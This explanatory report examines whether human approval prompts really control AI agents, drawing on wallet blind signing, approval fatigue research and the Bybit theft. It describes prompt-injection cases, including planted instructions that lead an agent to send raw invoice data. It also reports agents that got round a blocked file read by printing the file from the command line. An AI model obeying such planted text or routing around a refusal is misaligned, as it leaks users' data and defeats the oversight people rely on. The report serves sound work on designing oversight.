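# Blind signing and approval fatigue in human sign-off for AI agent actions

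## What must hold for a person's approval to control what an agent does?

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands, sending messages or paying bills. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many agents stop before a consequential step and ask a person to allow or refuse it. Developers and policymakers call this a "human in the loop". In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) count it among the three safeguards that commercial agents rely on most.

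Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fix a bug. Partway through, a box appears in the terminal with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" Anthropic reproduces this prompt in its documentation, with four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to an automatic mode; and no. The developer chooses yes and the tests run. This is the product's Manual mode. In current versions, interactive sessions start by default in the automatic mode, where Anthropic says a second AI model reviews the actions in the user's place.

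### Between proposal and execution

The proposal to run `npm test` comes from a large language model, a program that produces text and cannot run anything on its own. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool (such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line) and the inputs for it. A separate program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. A single session can go through hundreds of these rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

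An approval prompt is a request from the harness that a person allow or refuse one action the model has proposed, before the action runs. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes the pause in four steps. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. It then returns the pending request with a saved copy of its state. The developer's application approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes from the saved state. The application can store that state for as long as the review takes, whether seconds or much longer.

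Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, rather than the model inside it, enforces the permission rules, so instructions to the model influence what it tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. If a malicious web page has misled the model, Claude Code can still stop the resulting tool call and ask the person for approval.

The timing of approval matters as much as its enforcement. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes approving an agent's actions from the long-standing practice of reviewing code after it is written. A command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code a developer later reviews. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that they see its inputs before the call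 is made.

### Five conditions

A person's click on "yes" controls what an agent does only if the prompt matches what will run. The reviewer must also be able to understand the prompt, have the context to judge it, and pay attention to it. They must be able to refuse while refusing can still stop the action.

These conditions are a special case of a more general account. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that people oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For approval prompts, match and refusal fall under causal power, understanding and context under knowledge, and attention under self-control. Intentions are less of a worry when the files and money are the reviewer's own, but they can still conflict. Mitchell,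 Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same person is both user and overseer, and the user wants the task finished.

**The action that runs must match the one the person approved.** Payment security calls this principle What You See Is What You Sign. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, applies it to bank transfers, where the customer should be able to identify the target account and the amount. The principle is violated if malware changes the account number after the customer confirms and the bank executes the altered transfer. To prevent this, any change to the data should cancel the approval, and a final check tied to execution should verify that the customer authorised that exact transaction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026)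 applies the principle to agents. Its approval prompt shows the actual tool, file and recipient from a trusted record rather than the agent's paraphrase, and the system checks again if any of these change after the review. What runs can still differ from what the person approved if the command runs a script that changes while the request is waiting.

The person must **understand** the prompt, and even an accurate prompt can be unreadable. Zhong and colleagues reproduce such a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user had asked to replace "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The prompt displayed a dense line of shell script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error and stops if it does not, makes the substitution, and then searches the file for both words. A user who does not read shell script could not have distinguished this line from one that emptied the file.

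**Context.** Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Let the Agent Do It?* that reviewers of an agent's request have to judge both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. The approval prompt may not tell them either. For example, the prompt for `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling a program in the Rust language, looks the same whether or not the project includes a malicious component. If it does, Zhong and colleagues explain, the command can set off a script that reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

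The missing facts can also concern earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the file was created can see that sending it breaks the user's restriction.

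Some context exists only in the user's head. Whether it is safe to delete every .tmp file in a project depends on how that user works, so Wang and colleagues think automation cannot fully replace the person. A sound decision therefore needs both the user's knowledge of what they wanted and the harness's record of what the agent has done, available in the same place at the same time.

**Attention.** A reviewer who could judge the prompt may still not do so, because judging it takes more work than a single click suggests. Mitchell and colleagues list what an approver has to do at each decision: assess it as an expert in the task, foresee unintended outcomes, follow the agent's multi-step plan, and keep its goals, current state and earlier actions in mind. The work can also be dull. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that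 any normal person's mind would wander. With an agent, the condition fails when a developer who has approved forty harmless commands approves the forty-first by reflex, and that one deletes a directory. Habituation (a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence) and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself) both contribute to this.

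**Refusing must change what happens.** Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive. A person who loses an hour's progress by refusing a command still has control. But if an agent asks for approval to read a password file after it has already sent the contents elsewhere, the person has no control, because refusing cannot undo the leak.

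Even a timely refusal can achieve little if the agent reaches the same end another way. In some of the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the harness blocked an agent from opening a file with the built-in reading tool, and the agent printed the file from the command line instead. Salerno and colleagues therefore want permission systems to distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. Claude Code partly does this. A bare "no" in the main conversation stops the agent's turn, while a "no" with a comment gives the model the comment as the reason and lets it continue.

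All five conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree needed depends on the stakes. Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. For example, even the clearest approval prompt gives a person no control over the agent if they don't read it.

### Blind signing and approval fatigue

Blind signing means approving something whose content or effect the approver cannot read or check. The term comes from cryptocurrency wallets, the programs people use to hold and spend digital currency. In the usual sequence described in *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a website assembles a block of data that encodes a transaction, the wallet displays the data, the user authorises it, and the wallet produces a digital signature. Engineers designed this process first for computers to verify the result and second for people to read it. A person who signs blind may well have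 looked at the screen. *Why Clear Signing Is Becoming Essential in the AI Era*, a help page from the wallet company imToken, lists a function name, a run of hexadecimal digits, or just the word "Approve" as typical contents. All of this may be accurate and still give the user no basis for a decision.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Unlike a blind signer, a fatigued reviewer would do better if they were rested and had only one prompt and plenty of time.

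The obvious fixes for blind signing and approval fatigue each make the other problem worse. Blind signing calls for fuller prompts that show the exact command, its likely effects and the steps that led to it, but these take longer to read. If a session brings sixty prompts, reading them takes five minutes at five seconds each and forty minutes at forty seconds each. Faced with forty minutes of prompts, many people would rather do the task themselves or stop reading. Asking about more actions has the same effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second system nominally has more oversight but can be less safe, because every referral makes the reviewer more likely to approve without looking. The argument is based on modelling rather than observation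 of people, but the mechanism is plausible.

Reducing approval fatigue can leave the user with too little information. If one line, "update the project's dependencies and settings", replaces the sixty prompts, the user will read all of it but learn almost nothing about what will run. Organising the information better may reduce this conflict. In the invoice case, a prompt could show the one earlier step that matters next to the pending request, so the reviewer wouldn't have to read the full log.

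### Measuring a reviewer

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates harmful proposals from harmless ones:

- catch rate = harmful proposals refused ÷ all harmful proposals
- false refusal rate = harmless proposals refused ÷ all harmless proposals

A reviewer's catch rate (the share of bad proposals refused) has to be read alongside their false refusal rate (the share of good proposals refused). A reviewer who refuses everything scores 100% on both, and the agent can do no work. One who approves everything scores zero on both, and one who ignores the prompts and refuses three in ten at random scores about 30% on both. Only a catch rate above the false refusal rate is evidence that the reviewer is telling good proposals from bad. Hossain and colleagues report both measures because an interface can reduce unsafe approvals by making people reject everything.

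Harmful proposals are usually rare, which makes other statistics misleading. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a careful reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 10% false refusal rate stops 9 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones. More than nine in ten refusals are then mistakes, so the safeguard will feel like a nuisance to the user even while it works. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a person who approves all 1,000 proposals without reading them is right 99% of the time, while the careful reviewer is right 90% of the time. A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 990 of these proposals.

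### Why look at wallets and login prompts?

People have been answering approval requests from agents for only a few years. Large numbers of people have answered much the same yes-or-no question in wallets and login systems for longer, with attackers trying to get them to answer wrongly. Wallets and login systems each isolate a different part of the problem.

A wallet signature can move everything in the wallet, and there is usually no bank to reverse it, so users have every reason to pay attention. If they still approve thefts, the screen probably didn't show them what they were approving. A login prompt, by contrast, asks the owner of an account a simple question in a phone app, which is whether to allow a sign-in. The owner already knows the most important fact, whether they are trying to log in. When owners let a stranger in anyway, inattention or exasperation is a more likely explanation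 than unreadable data.

Agents can combine both difficulties by asking the user to approve a long series of hard-to-read commands. Unlike in either comparison, the request comes from an assistant that the user has already given the task, and every refusal delays work the user wants done.

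## What do wallet users understand of the transactions they sign?

A cryptocurrency wallet holds a private key, a secret number that proves control of an account. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep and check. An Ethereum account can send payments and call smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that hold and move digital tokens. A token-trading website is mostly a front end to such contracts, and it needs the user's signature before it can move the user's tokens.

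### From the website to the ledger

Suppose someone visits an exchange site to swap 100 USDC, a token worth about a dollar each, for another token. Signing takes four steps:

1. The site builds a transaction. It names the contract to call, the amount of Ethereum's own currency to send along, and a block of data (the calldata) with instructions for the contract.
2. The wallet displays some version of this transaction, with buttons to confirm or reject it.
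3. If the user confirms, the wallet reduces the content to a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and signs the hash with the private key.
4. The wallet sends the signed transaction to the network. The network's computers check the signature, run the contract and record the result, which nobody can then reverse.

The signature proves that the holder of the key authorised this exact data. It proves nothing about whether they understood it.

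For some requests, the user only signs a message and pays no fee, and the website receives the signature to use later. Scammers exploit this. In *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain that the scammer first receives the victim's signed message, then submits it to the blockchain.

### An unlimited approval

The exchange in the example needs permission to take the user's USDC. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), a widely used standard for Ethereum tokens, defines a function for granting it, `approve`, which takes a spender and an amount. The spender can then withdraw tokens repeatedly, up to that total. MetaMask, which makes a popular wallet, says in its help page *What is a token approval?* that the amount can far exceed what the user owns. If it does, the spender can also take tokens that arrive later.

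Many honest sites request approval for a practically unlimited amount, which saves the user a fee and a click on each later trade. MetaMask's swap feature does this by default on the main Ethereum network, though users can override it. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) documented unlimited requests in all 22 applications it covered, and 60% of users had granted at least one. Only 5 of 31 interfaces let people change the amount. Wallets have since added editable caps, but *ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026), a proposal to make approvals expire, still describes approvals much larger than the immediate purchase as common.

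A thief's request for an unlimited approval is therefore routine, and it may differ from an honest application's request only in the spender's address. Approving an honest application also carries some risk. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* reports more than $65 million in losses from flaws in applications that users had already approved.

### One permission, several formats

A user can grant the same permission by signing a message called a permit. Spark, a cryptocurrency company, explains that the permit is included in the same transaction as the trade, so the user pays for one transaction instead of two. The format of the request determines how much the user can learn from it.

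A bare hash is the worst case. Garreau, in *web3.py Patterns*, a tutorial for Ethereum developers, warns that nobody can tell at a glance whether a hash stands for a harmless message or for a transaction that lets an attacker move their tokens. Raw data does contain the details, in a form meant for machines. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), an article by a security company, reproduces one such string of more than 300 hexadecimal digits. Cut into blocks of 64 digits, it has the layout of a permit:

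```
owner     0x8c1ed7e19abaa9f23c476da86dc1577f1ef401f5
spender   0x7a250d5630b4cf539739df2c5dacb4c659f2488d
value     115792089237316195423570985008687907853269984665640564039457584007913129639935
nonce     0
deadline  1672363039
```

Wallets can show labelled fields of this kind under EIP-712, a standard for signing structured data. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans proposed it in *EIP 712* because wallets were showing users "an opaque hex string". The website sends the wallet a description of the fields, their values, and a "domain" that identifies the application, for example by its name and contract address. The user's signature also covers the domain, so a signature meant for one application does not work in another.

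EIP-712 labels the values but does not explain them. The value above is 2^256 − 1, the largest number the field can hold, so it covers all of that token the owner has or will ever have. The deadline is given in seconds since 1970 and falls on 30 December 2022. The spender could be an exchange or a thief, and the domain doesn't show which, because in a permit it identifies the token's own contract, which is genuine in both cases.

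Websites also ask for signatures on plain text, mostly for logins. The wallet adds a fixed prefix so that the signed text cannot also be used as a transaction. Anyone can read such a message, but nothing ensures that the wording describes what the signature will do. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan give the example of a phishing site that writes "verify your account to continue". They also cite attacks in which a thief uses a login message that the victim signed on one site to enter the victim's account on another.

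A request can be a theft even when the contract is familiar and the price is sensible. Chen, Luo and colleagues describe a scam on Blur, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital items such as artworks). The victim signs an order to sell an NFT for 5 ETH, about what they expect to receive, but the scammer has set the fee to 100% and named himself as its recipient. Blur's genuine contract then transfers the NFT to the scammer, returns his 5 ETH as the fee, and pays the seller nothing.

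### What users check and what they sign

Qin and Duan surveyed 50 wallet users, three quarters of whom had more than a year's experience. When a request appears, 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient. Few said they look at the network or the expiry time, which help determine where and for how long a signature is valid. Respondents found function names hardest to understand. Asked what they trust, 64% named a familiar wallet or brand, and 32% said they rely on contract data. Respondents were describing their own habits and probably overstated how careful they are.

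The checks users do make would not have caught the Blur scam. Checking the recipient can also fail, because scammers create addresses that resemble ones the user has dealt with before. *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning* (2025) tested wallets against this trick, and only three explicitly warned the user when they tried to pay the false address.

Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated MetaMask requests and asked whether they would sign. Twelve (40%) signed the phishing request, and 12 signed the unlimited approval. Thirteen (43.3%) signed an ordinary approval with a limit, and 13 signed the suspicious contract.

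People rated the unlimited approval as riskier than the ordinary one (4.33 against 2.93 out of 5), yet signed the two about equally often. They rated the phishing request at 3.10, slightly less risky than a login to the NFT marketplace OpenSea (3.27), and were fairly confident in their decisions about the phishing request (3.80 out of 5).

If the unlimited approval, the suspicious contract and the phishing request count as harmful, the group's catch rate was about 59% and its false refusal rate on the other five requests was about 51%. That gap is small for experienced users, and with 30 people it could easily be due to chance. The participants also weren't making transactions of their own, so they couldn't compare each request with what they intended to do. This makes them more likely to refuse harmless requests than they would be in real use.

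### Decoding the request

For their main experiment, Qin and Duan built a screen that adds three things to the standard wallet display: a plain-language sentence at the top, such as "You are granting Uniswap permission to spend up to 100 USDC on your behalf"; highlights on the important fields below it; and a green, yellow or red risk label with a short reason. They randomly assigned 128 people with wallet experience to this decoded screen or to a copy of MetaMask's standard one. Each person judged, in random order, six requests that experts had already sorted into risk classes.

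| Request | Risk class | Signed with standard screen | Signed with decoded screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to OpenSea | low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create an NFT | low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens to another blockchain | medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited approval | high | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | high | 32.7% | 17.7% |

If signing is correct for the low- and medium-risk requests and refusing is correct for the high-risk ones, decoding raised accuracy from 60% to 89% at low risk and from 65% to 86% at high risk (the catch rate). At medium risk, it lowered accuracy from 71% to 59%. The false refusal rate across the low- and medium-risk requests still fell from 35% to 26%, so decoding did more than make people refuse everything.

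It also seemed easier to use. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the mental demand at 42.6 with decoding and 67.8 without, and frustration at 38.7 and 61.2. Average confidence rose a little, from 3.85 to 4.12 out of 5. But confidence was a poor guide to safety, since people with the standard screen rated theirs at 3.90 for the phishing request and a third of them signed it.

Some of Qin and Duan's figures conflict. They report overall accuracy of 67.9% and 84.2% for the two groups, but averaging the six requests gives about 65% and 78%. They write that both groups scored above 85% on low- and medium-risk requests, which their table contradicts. The table's percentages fit groups of 52 and 51 people instead of 64 each, so about 25 participants seem to be missing from it. The decoded screen adds about seven seconds per request in one set of figures and one second in another. The large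 differences on the high-risk requests would remain after most of these corrections, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the colours partly gave away the answer. A participant could refuse the unlimited approval because the label was red, without learning what an unlimited approval is. Participants' comments suggest that some did this. About 48 people in the decoded group mentioned the risk labels and colours, and 12 mentioned the plain-language explanations. One said that the red icon "made me stop for a second". The study had no group that saw the explanations without the colours, so it cannot separate their effects.

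The medium-risk requests come closest to testing whether the explanations gave people a firm grasp of what they were signing, because users cannot decide from a yellow label alone whether to sign. The decoded screen did not help with these requests. Signatures on the legitimate transfer between blockchains fell by 22 percentage points, and several participants complained that they could not tell what made a request "medium".

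So the experiment is good evidence that people will heed a correct warning, but much weaker evidence that they understood the transaction. This matters when the software makes a mistake, because someone who follows the colour will sign a theft that the decoder has labelled green. One participant worried about this, saying a wrong explanation "would be worse than no explanation".

The study's design also limits the result. Participants used a simulator with no money in it, and with their own savings at stake they might have read more carefully or hurried to catch a price. A third of the requests were high-risk, a far larger share than an ordinary user would expect, and six requests are too few to cause fatigue. Two thirds of the participants had a background in IT, so the wider public might do worse with either screen.

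### Other evidence on comprehension

*Designing Wallet-Based User Intervention for Approval Phishing Mitigation* (Guan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 364 people were assigned to a control group or to one of four changes to the wallet. Suggesting a spending cap led more people to set one. An active warning about the spender and a delay before confirmation each significantly increased the share of people who cancelled phishing requests. A passive warning about the spender produced a smaller increase that could have been due to chance. In 23 interviews, users struggled to interpret suspicious details, and they focused on the outcome of the trade and overlooked the terms of the approval.

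The effect of the delay suggests that inattention, and not only unreadable data, explains some of the errors people make at the wallet screen. A pause alone does not make a request clearer, so some of the people who approve phishing requests could apparently have spotted the problem with the information they had.

*When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from wallet prompts in a very different setting. Experienced wallet users played Connect Four on a blockchain, with every move a transaction. In some games players confirmed each move in their wallet, and in others the software signed for them. Among the 39 players who tried both modes in a balanced order, the win rate was 21.2% with confirmation and 9.5% without. The difference was barely statistically significant, though the quality of individual moves was also higher with confirmation. Players nevertheless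 preferred the automatic mode and believed they played better in it.

Some players cancelled a move at the wallet screen and then made a different one. Of the 66 replacement moves, 30 were better than the original, 21 were equally good and 15 were worse. But these players had chosen the original move themselves and knew what they were confirming. Catching their own mistakes is much easier than detecting a hidden term in data that a stranger has assembled.

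A wallet can display the correct amount and recipient but omit the contract rules that determine whether the transfer succeeds. Panicker, Soremekun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding End-User Perception of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts*, surveyed 110 people about USDT, a token tied to the dollar. Its operator can freeze a user's account, pause all transfers or replace the contract's code. When MetaMask's screens showed transfers that had failed for such reasons, at most 35.8% of respondents found the screens sufficient to understand the risk, while 82.7% understood the outcome of a successful transfer. People who rated themselves as skilled programmers or experienced cryptocurrency users did not do significantly better.

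### What misleading requests cost

Scam Sniffer, a company that tracks wallet phishing, counted 106,106 victims who lost $83.85 million in 2025 to websites that trick people into signing harmful transactions. Losses were $494 million in 2024 and $295 million in 2023. These figures are lower bounds because the company counts only thefts it can trace. The largest loss in 2025, $6.5 million, came from one permit signature.

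Users may not have become better at reading requests. Scam Sniffer found that losses rose and fell with trading activity, and suspects that some attackers moved to methods harder to trace. A new Ethereum feature also let thieves bundle several harmful operations into a single signature, which cost two victims $2.54 million in August 2025.

Permits look especially dangerous in older data from Chen, Luo and colleagues, who searched 300 days of Ethereum transactions up to October 2023. About 5% of `approve` transactions were phishing, compared with 46% of `permit` transactions. About 40% of victims took no remedial action after their loss. Figures like these count only the requests that people signed. Nobody knows how many they refused, so we can't calculate what share of phishing requests users catch.

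Scam Sniffer's 2025 total also excludes the $1.46 billion stolen that February from the exchange Bybit, where the people deceived at the signing screen were responsible for company funds.

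## How did several signers approve the Bybit theft, and would readable signing have stopped it?

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, then the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, Fortune reported that day (McGrath, 2025). It was the industry's largest theft until October 2026, when Binance lost about $6.3 billion, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026).

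The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps offline and uses to top up the "hot" wallet that pays its customers. Bybit's cold wallet was a multi-signature contract, meaning that it acted only after at least three people had signed the same transaction, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Three people signed with genuine keys, and the contract executed the signed transaction. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) notes that auditors had examined the contract but not the interface people used to approve its transactions.

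### What the signers saw and what they signed

Each signer used a computer to view the pending transaction on the website of Safe, the company that provides this type of wallet. The signer then confirmed it on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key and has its own screen.

The attackers had altered Safe's website so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When Bybit moved money out of cold storage, the page showed the signers a routine transfer, but their hardware wallets received a different transaction. That transaction replaced the program that controls the cold wallet with the attackers' own. The attackers then emptied the wallet, which held 401,347 ether (Ethereum's currency) among other assets.

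Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to a summary of his account by CertiK, a blockchain security company, Zhou said that all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on the page, and that the page's web address was Safe's. The web address was bound to look right because the site was genuine and only its content was false. Zhou also said he did not verify the transaction data on his Ledger, the hardware wallet, before signing. The evidence about the other signers is only secondhand. Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that Bybit's signers approved without checking the full details on the device.

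### Why three signatures protected no better than one

Suppose a transaction needs three approvals, and each signer catches 90% of harmful transactions. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If they all look at the same evidence and make the same mistakes, one attack in ten succeeds, the same as with a single signer.

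Most groups fall somewhere in between. Say that in 5% of attacks the thieves control a display that every signer relies on, so that nobody notices anything, and that in the other 95% the signers err independently. The share of attacks that succeed is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

A fourth signer lowers this to about 5.0%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%. Adding signers also increases false refusals. If each of three signers independently refuses 10% of harmless transactions, the group blocks 1 − 0.9³, or about 27% of them.

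The Bybit signers all relied on the same false display. Investigators from the security company Sygnia found the altered page code in the browser caches of all three signers' computers, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. Anyone who judged the transaction by that page had no chance of catching the theft, so three such signers gave no more protection than one.

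Splitting the key among more people doesn't solve this, because all the signers can endorse the same malicious request if they trust one compromised service (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026, *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*). In *The Bybit Incident*, Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) call for validating each transaction through several independent channels.

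Trail of Bits describes how to do such a check. The signer decodes the transaction on their main computer, confirms that its hash matches the one on the hardware wallet, and then repeats the decoding on a separate computer. This takes several minutes per transaction, which Trail of Bits considers unrealistic for ordinary users. But an exchange moving a large part of its reserves can reasonably ask three signers to spend a few minutes each.

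The second check has to be independent of the first. Four Pillars, a research company, describes a similar theft from Radiant Capital, a lending service. Radiant's developers looked at the Safe page and ran a simulation, which predicts what a transaction will do. Both looked normal because malware on a developer's machine was intercepting the transaction data, but the signing device received a request to transfer ownership of Radiant's contracts. Three managers who approve an AI agent's payment after reading the agent's own summary would be in much the same position as these developers.

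### The field that gave the theft away

The signers' devices received the real transaction, so in principle a careful signer could have caught it there. It came as an EIP-712 message, the format with labelled fields. It is not clear what the three devices actually displayed. A device that could not display EIP-712 fields would have left its owner to sign blind. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the request in MetaMask and on a Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet that does show the fields. The important ones compare as follows:

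| Field | Ordinary transfer of ether | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| to | the receiving wallet | the attackers' contract |
| value | the amount | 0 |
| data | empty | an encoded instruction |
| operation | 0 | 1 |

The operation field was decisive. If it is set to 0, the wallet sends money or an instruction to another address. If it is set to 1, the wallet makes what engineers call a delegate call, running another contract's code as if that code were its own. The code can then change anything in the wallet, including the program that controls it.

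A signer had to know all this to be alarmed by a single digit. The data field didn't help, because EIP-712 only labels it "data". Rivas and colleagues explain that the standard cannot display an operation nested inside another. The wallet software would have to know that "to" and "data" together form a second instruction, and how to decode it. Even then, the wallet would have shown the function name as `transfer`, because the attackers had given their function the same name and layout as an ordinary token transfer.

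Bybit had also used a delegate call before. On 14 January, five weeks before the theft, it moved a token called mETH with a legitimate transaction of similar form. A signer who remembered that transaction could have mistaken the new request for another of the same kind.

The data was hard to interpret, but if the signers' devices displayed the transaction's fields, the signers missed a discrepancy they could have noticed without understanding delegate calls. Bybit's usual transfers from this wallet sent ether directly, so the value on the device should have matched the amount on the page, but it would have shown as zero. Rivas and colleagues fault the signers for trusting the page, and add that designers of such systems should expect people to sign blind.

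### How clear signing works

Clear signing means showing a transaction in plain language on a trusted screen before the user signs it. This is difficult because a wallet cannot interpret every contract's numbers on its own. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard that began at Ledger, lets someone who knows the contract write the translation once, in a file called a descriptor that any wallet can use.

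A descriptor has three parts. The context lists the contracts and blockchains to which the file applies, and the wallet must confirm that the transaction matches before using it. The metadata holds fixed facts such as the name of the contract's owner. The display part gives each function a short statement of purpose and tells the wallet how to format each value, for instance as a date or as an amount of a particular token. With the descriptor for the dollar token USDT, an encoded call becomes the following screen in Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730*:

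```
Send
Amount   1 USDT
To       vitalik.eth
```

For a spending approval, the file can set a threshold above which the wallet displays "Unlimited" instead of a 78-digit number.

Castillo and colleagues expect each application's developers to write its descriptors, since they know best what their functions do. Anyone may submit a descriptor to a public registry, where automatic checks test its format and whether it fits the contract. Sourcify, which verifies contract code and helps develop the standard, stresses that being listed in the registry does not make a descriptor safe. Auditors can publish a signed statement, called an attestation, that a descriptor faithfully represents its contract. Each wallet maker decides whose attestations to accept.

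Before the user signs, the wallet software fetches the matching descriptor and the hardware wallet displays the translated transaction on its own screen, according to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*. The transaction does not change. A tampered website can still show a false transfer on the computer, but it would not match what the device displays.

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, took over the registry from Ledger on 12 May 2026. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced the move as a way to end blind signing and named Bybit among the losses that blind signing had contributed to. As of 7 May, 44 applications, including Safe and the exchange Uniswap, had registered 346 descriptors, by Four Pillars' count. Trezor has since added clear signing to its devices. Ledger told developers in its *3rd quarter of 2026* notice that its Ethereum app would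 stop signing bare hashes of EIP-712 messages that September.

### Would it have stopped the theft?

Four Pillars argues that clear signing could have blocked the attack if the signers had checked their devices and the screens had described the transaction as "replacing contract logic", but both conditions are hard to meet.

Readable wording would have been hard to supply because the harmful step was inside the attackers' own contract. Safe can write a descriptor for the outer message, but no honest developer would have written one for the contract that message called. When a nested call has no descriptor, the standard lets the wallet show a hash of the call, and the contract's name if a trusted source supplies one. A well-written Safe descriptor could have translated the 1 in the operation field into a warning that outside code would run with full control of the wallet, but it could not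 have described what that code would do. Sourcify notes that the format cannot cover every case because it deliberately leaves out general-purpose programming to keep hardware wallets simple.

A warning of that kind might have been enough. The signers expected a transfer to their own hot wallet, but they would have seen a statement about outside code, with no amount or familiar recipient. Ledger now sells a service for Safe wallets that displays text such as "Send 40 ETH" on the device screen. If signers saw a line like that on every ordinary transfer, its absence would stand out.

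Readable signing only helps if signers read the screen, and Zhou did not check his device. Readable screens might have given the signers a reason to get into the habit of checking, but this is a guess.

Readable signing also covers only some transactions. Trezor shows its standard blind-signing warning when a contract has no descriptor. On Ledger devices, a transaction that starts in another company's wallet appears in plain language only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. Developers also have to update the descriptor whenever a contract changes. Four Pillars found no dedicated reward for auditors who review descriptors.

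Users must also be able to trust the translation. Castillo and colleagues warn of attackers who submit well-formed but misleading descriptors, such as one that points to a fake token named "USDT". The screen would then show the worthless token as a familiar dollar token.

Wallet makers can stop trusting a descriptor once someone exposes it as malicious. In *EIP-7730*, the standard's public discussion thread, one participant worried that this only returns the user to having no valid description. They proposed a separate status, "removed - malicious", so that a wallet could distinguish a contract whose descriptor was removed as malicious from one that nobody has described yet.

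### A rule that refuses without asking

As another defence, Rivas and colleagues suggest checking each transaction against a fixed policy. The policy for Bybit's cold wallet could have been short: operation must be 0, the data field must be empty, and the recipient must be on a list of the exchange's own wallets. The fraudulent transaction broke all three conditions.

Such a policy check avoids the problem of nested operations because it can refuse an instruction for being unfamiliar, whereas clear signing has to explain the instruction before a person can judge it. The check also works the same whether or not the signers are paying attention.

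The check would have had to happen before the signers released their signatures, or inside the contract itself. Safe's contract accepts a transaction from anyone who presents enough valid signatures, and the attackers submitted this one themselves. A service that reviewed transactions only once they were fully signed might not have finished before the attackers submitted this one.

Bybit did have a different kind of automated protection, an AI Risk Engine that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it did not stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such models look for unusual patterns, and that transactions obtained through deception may look normal. Check Point says its own system classified the Bybit transaction as a critical attack in real time, but the alert came from a blockchain log, so the transaction had already run. A rule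 against delegate calls does not depend on estimating how suspicious a transaction looks.

The rule above would also block some legitimate transactions, such as the mETH transfer in January. Syed and colleagues' design for exchanges handles such cases by sending upgrades and other changes of control through a separate approval process, even when no money moves. It holds any transaction whose effects it cannot identify. Rivas and colleagues propose a simpler wallet contract that can only send ether and tokens. It could not make delegate calls, so no rule would be needed to forbid them, and its few functions would be easy to show in readable form.

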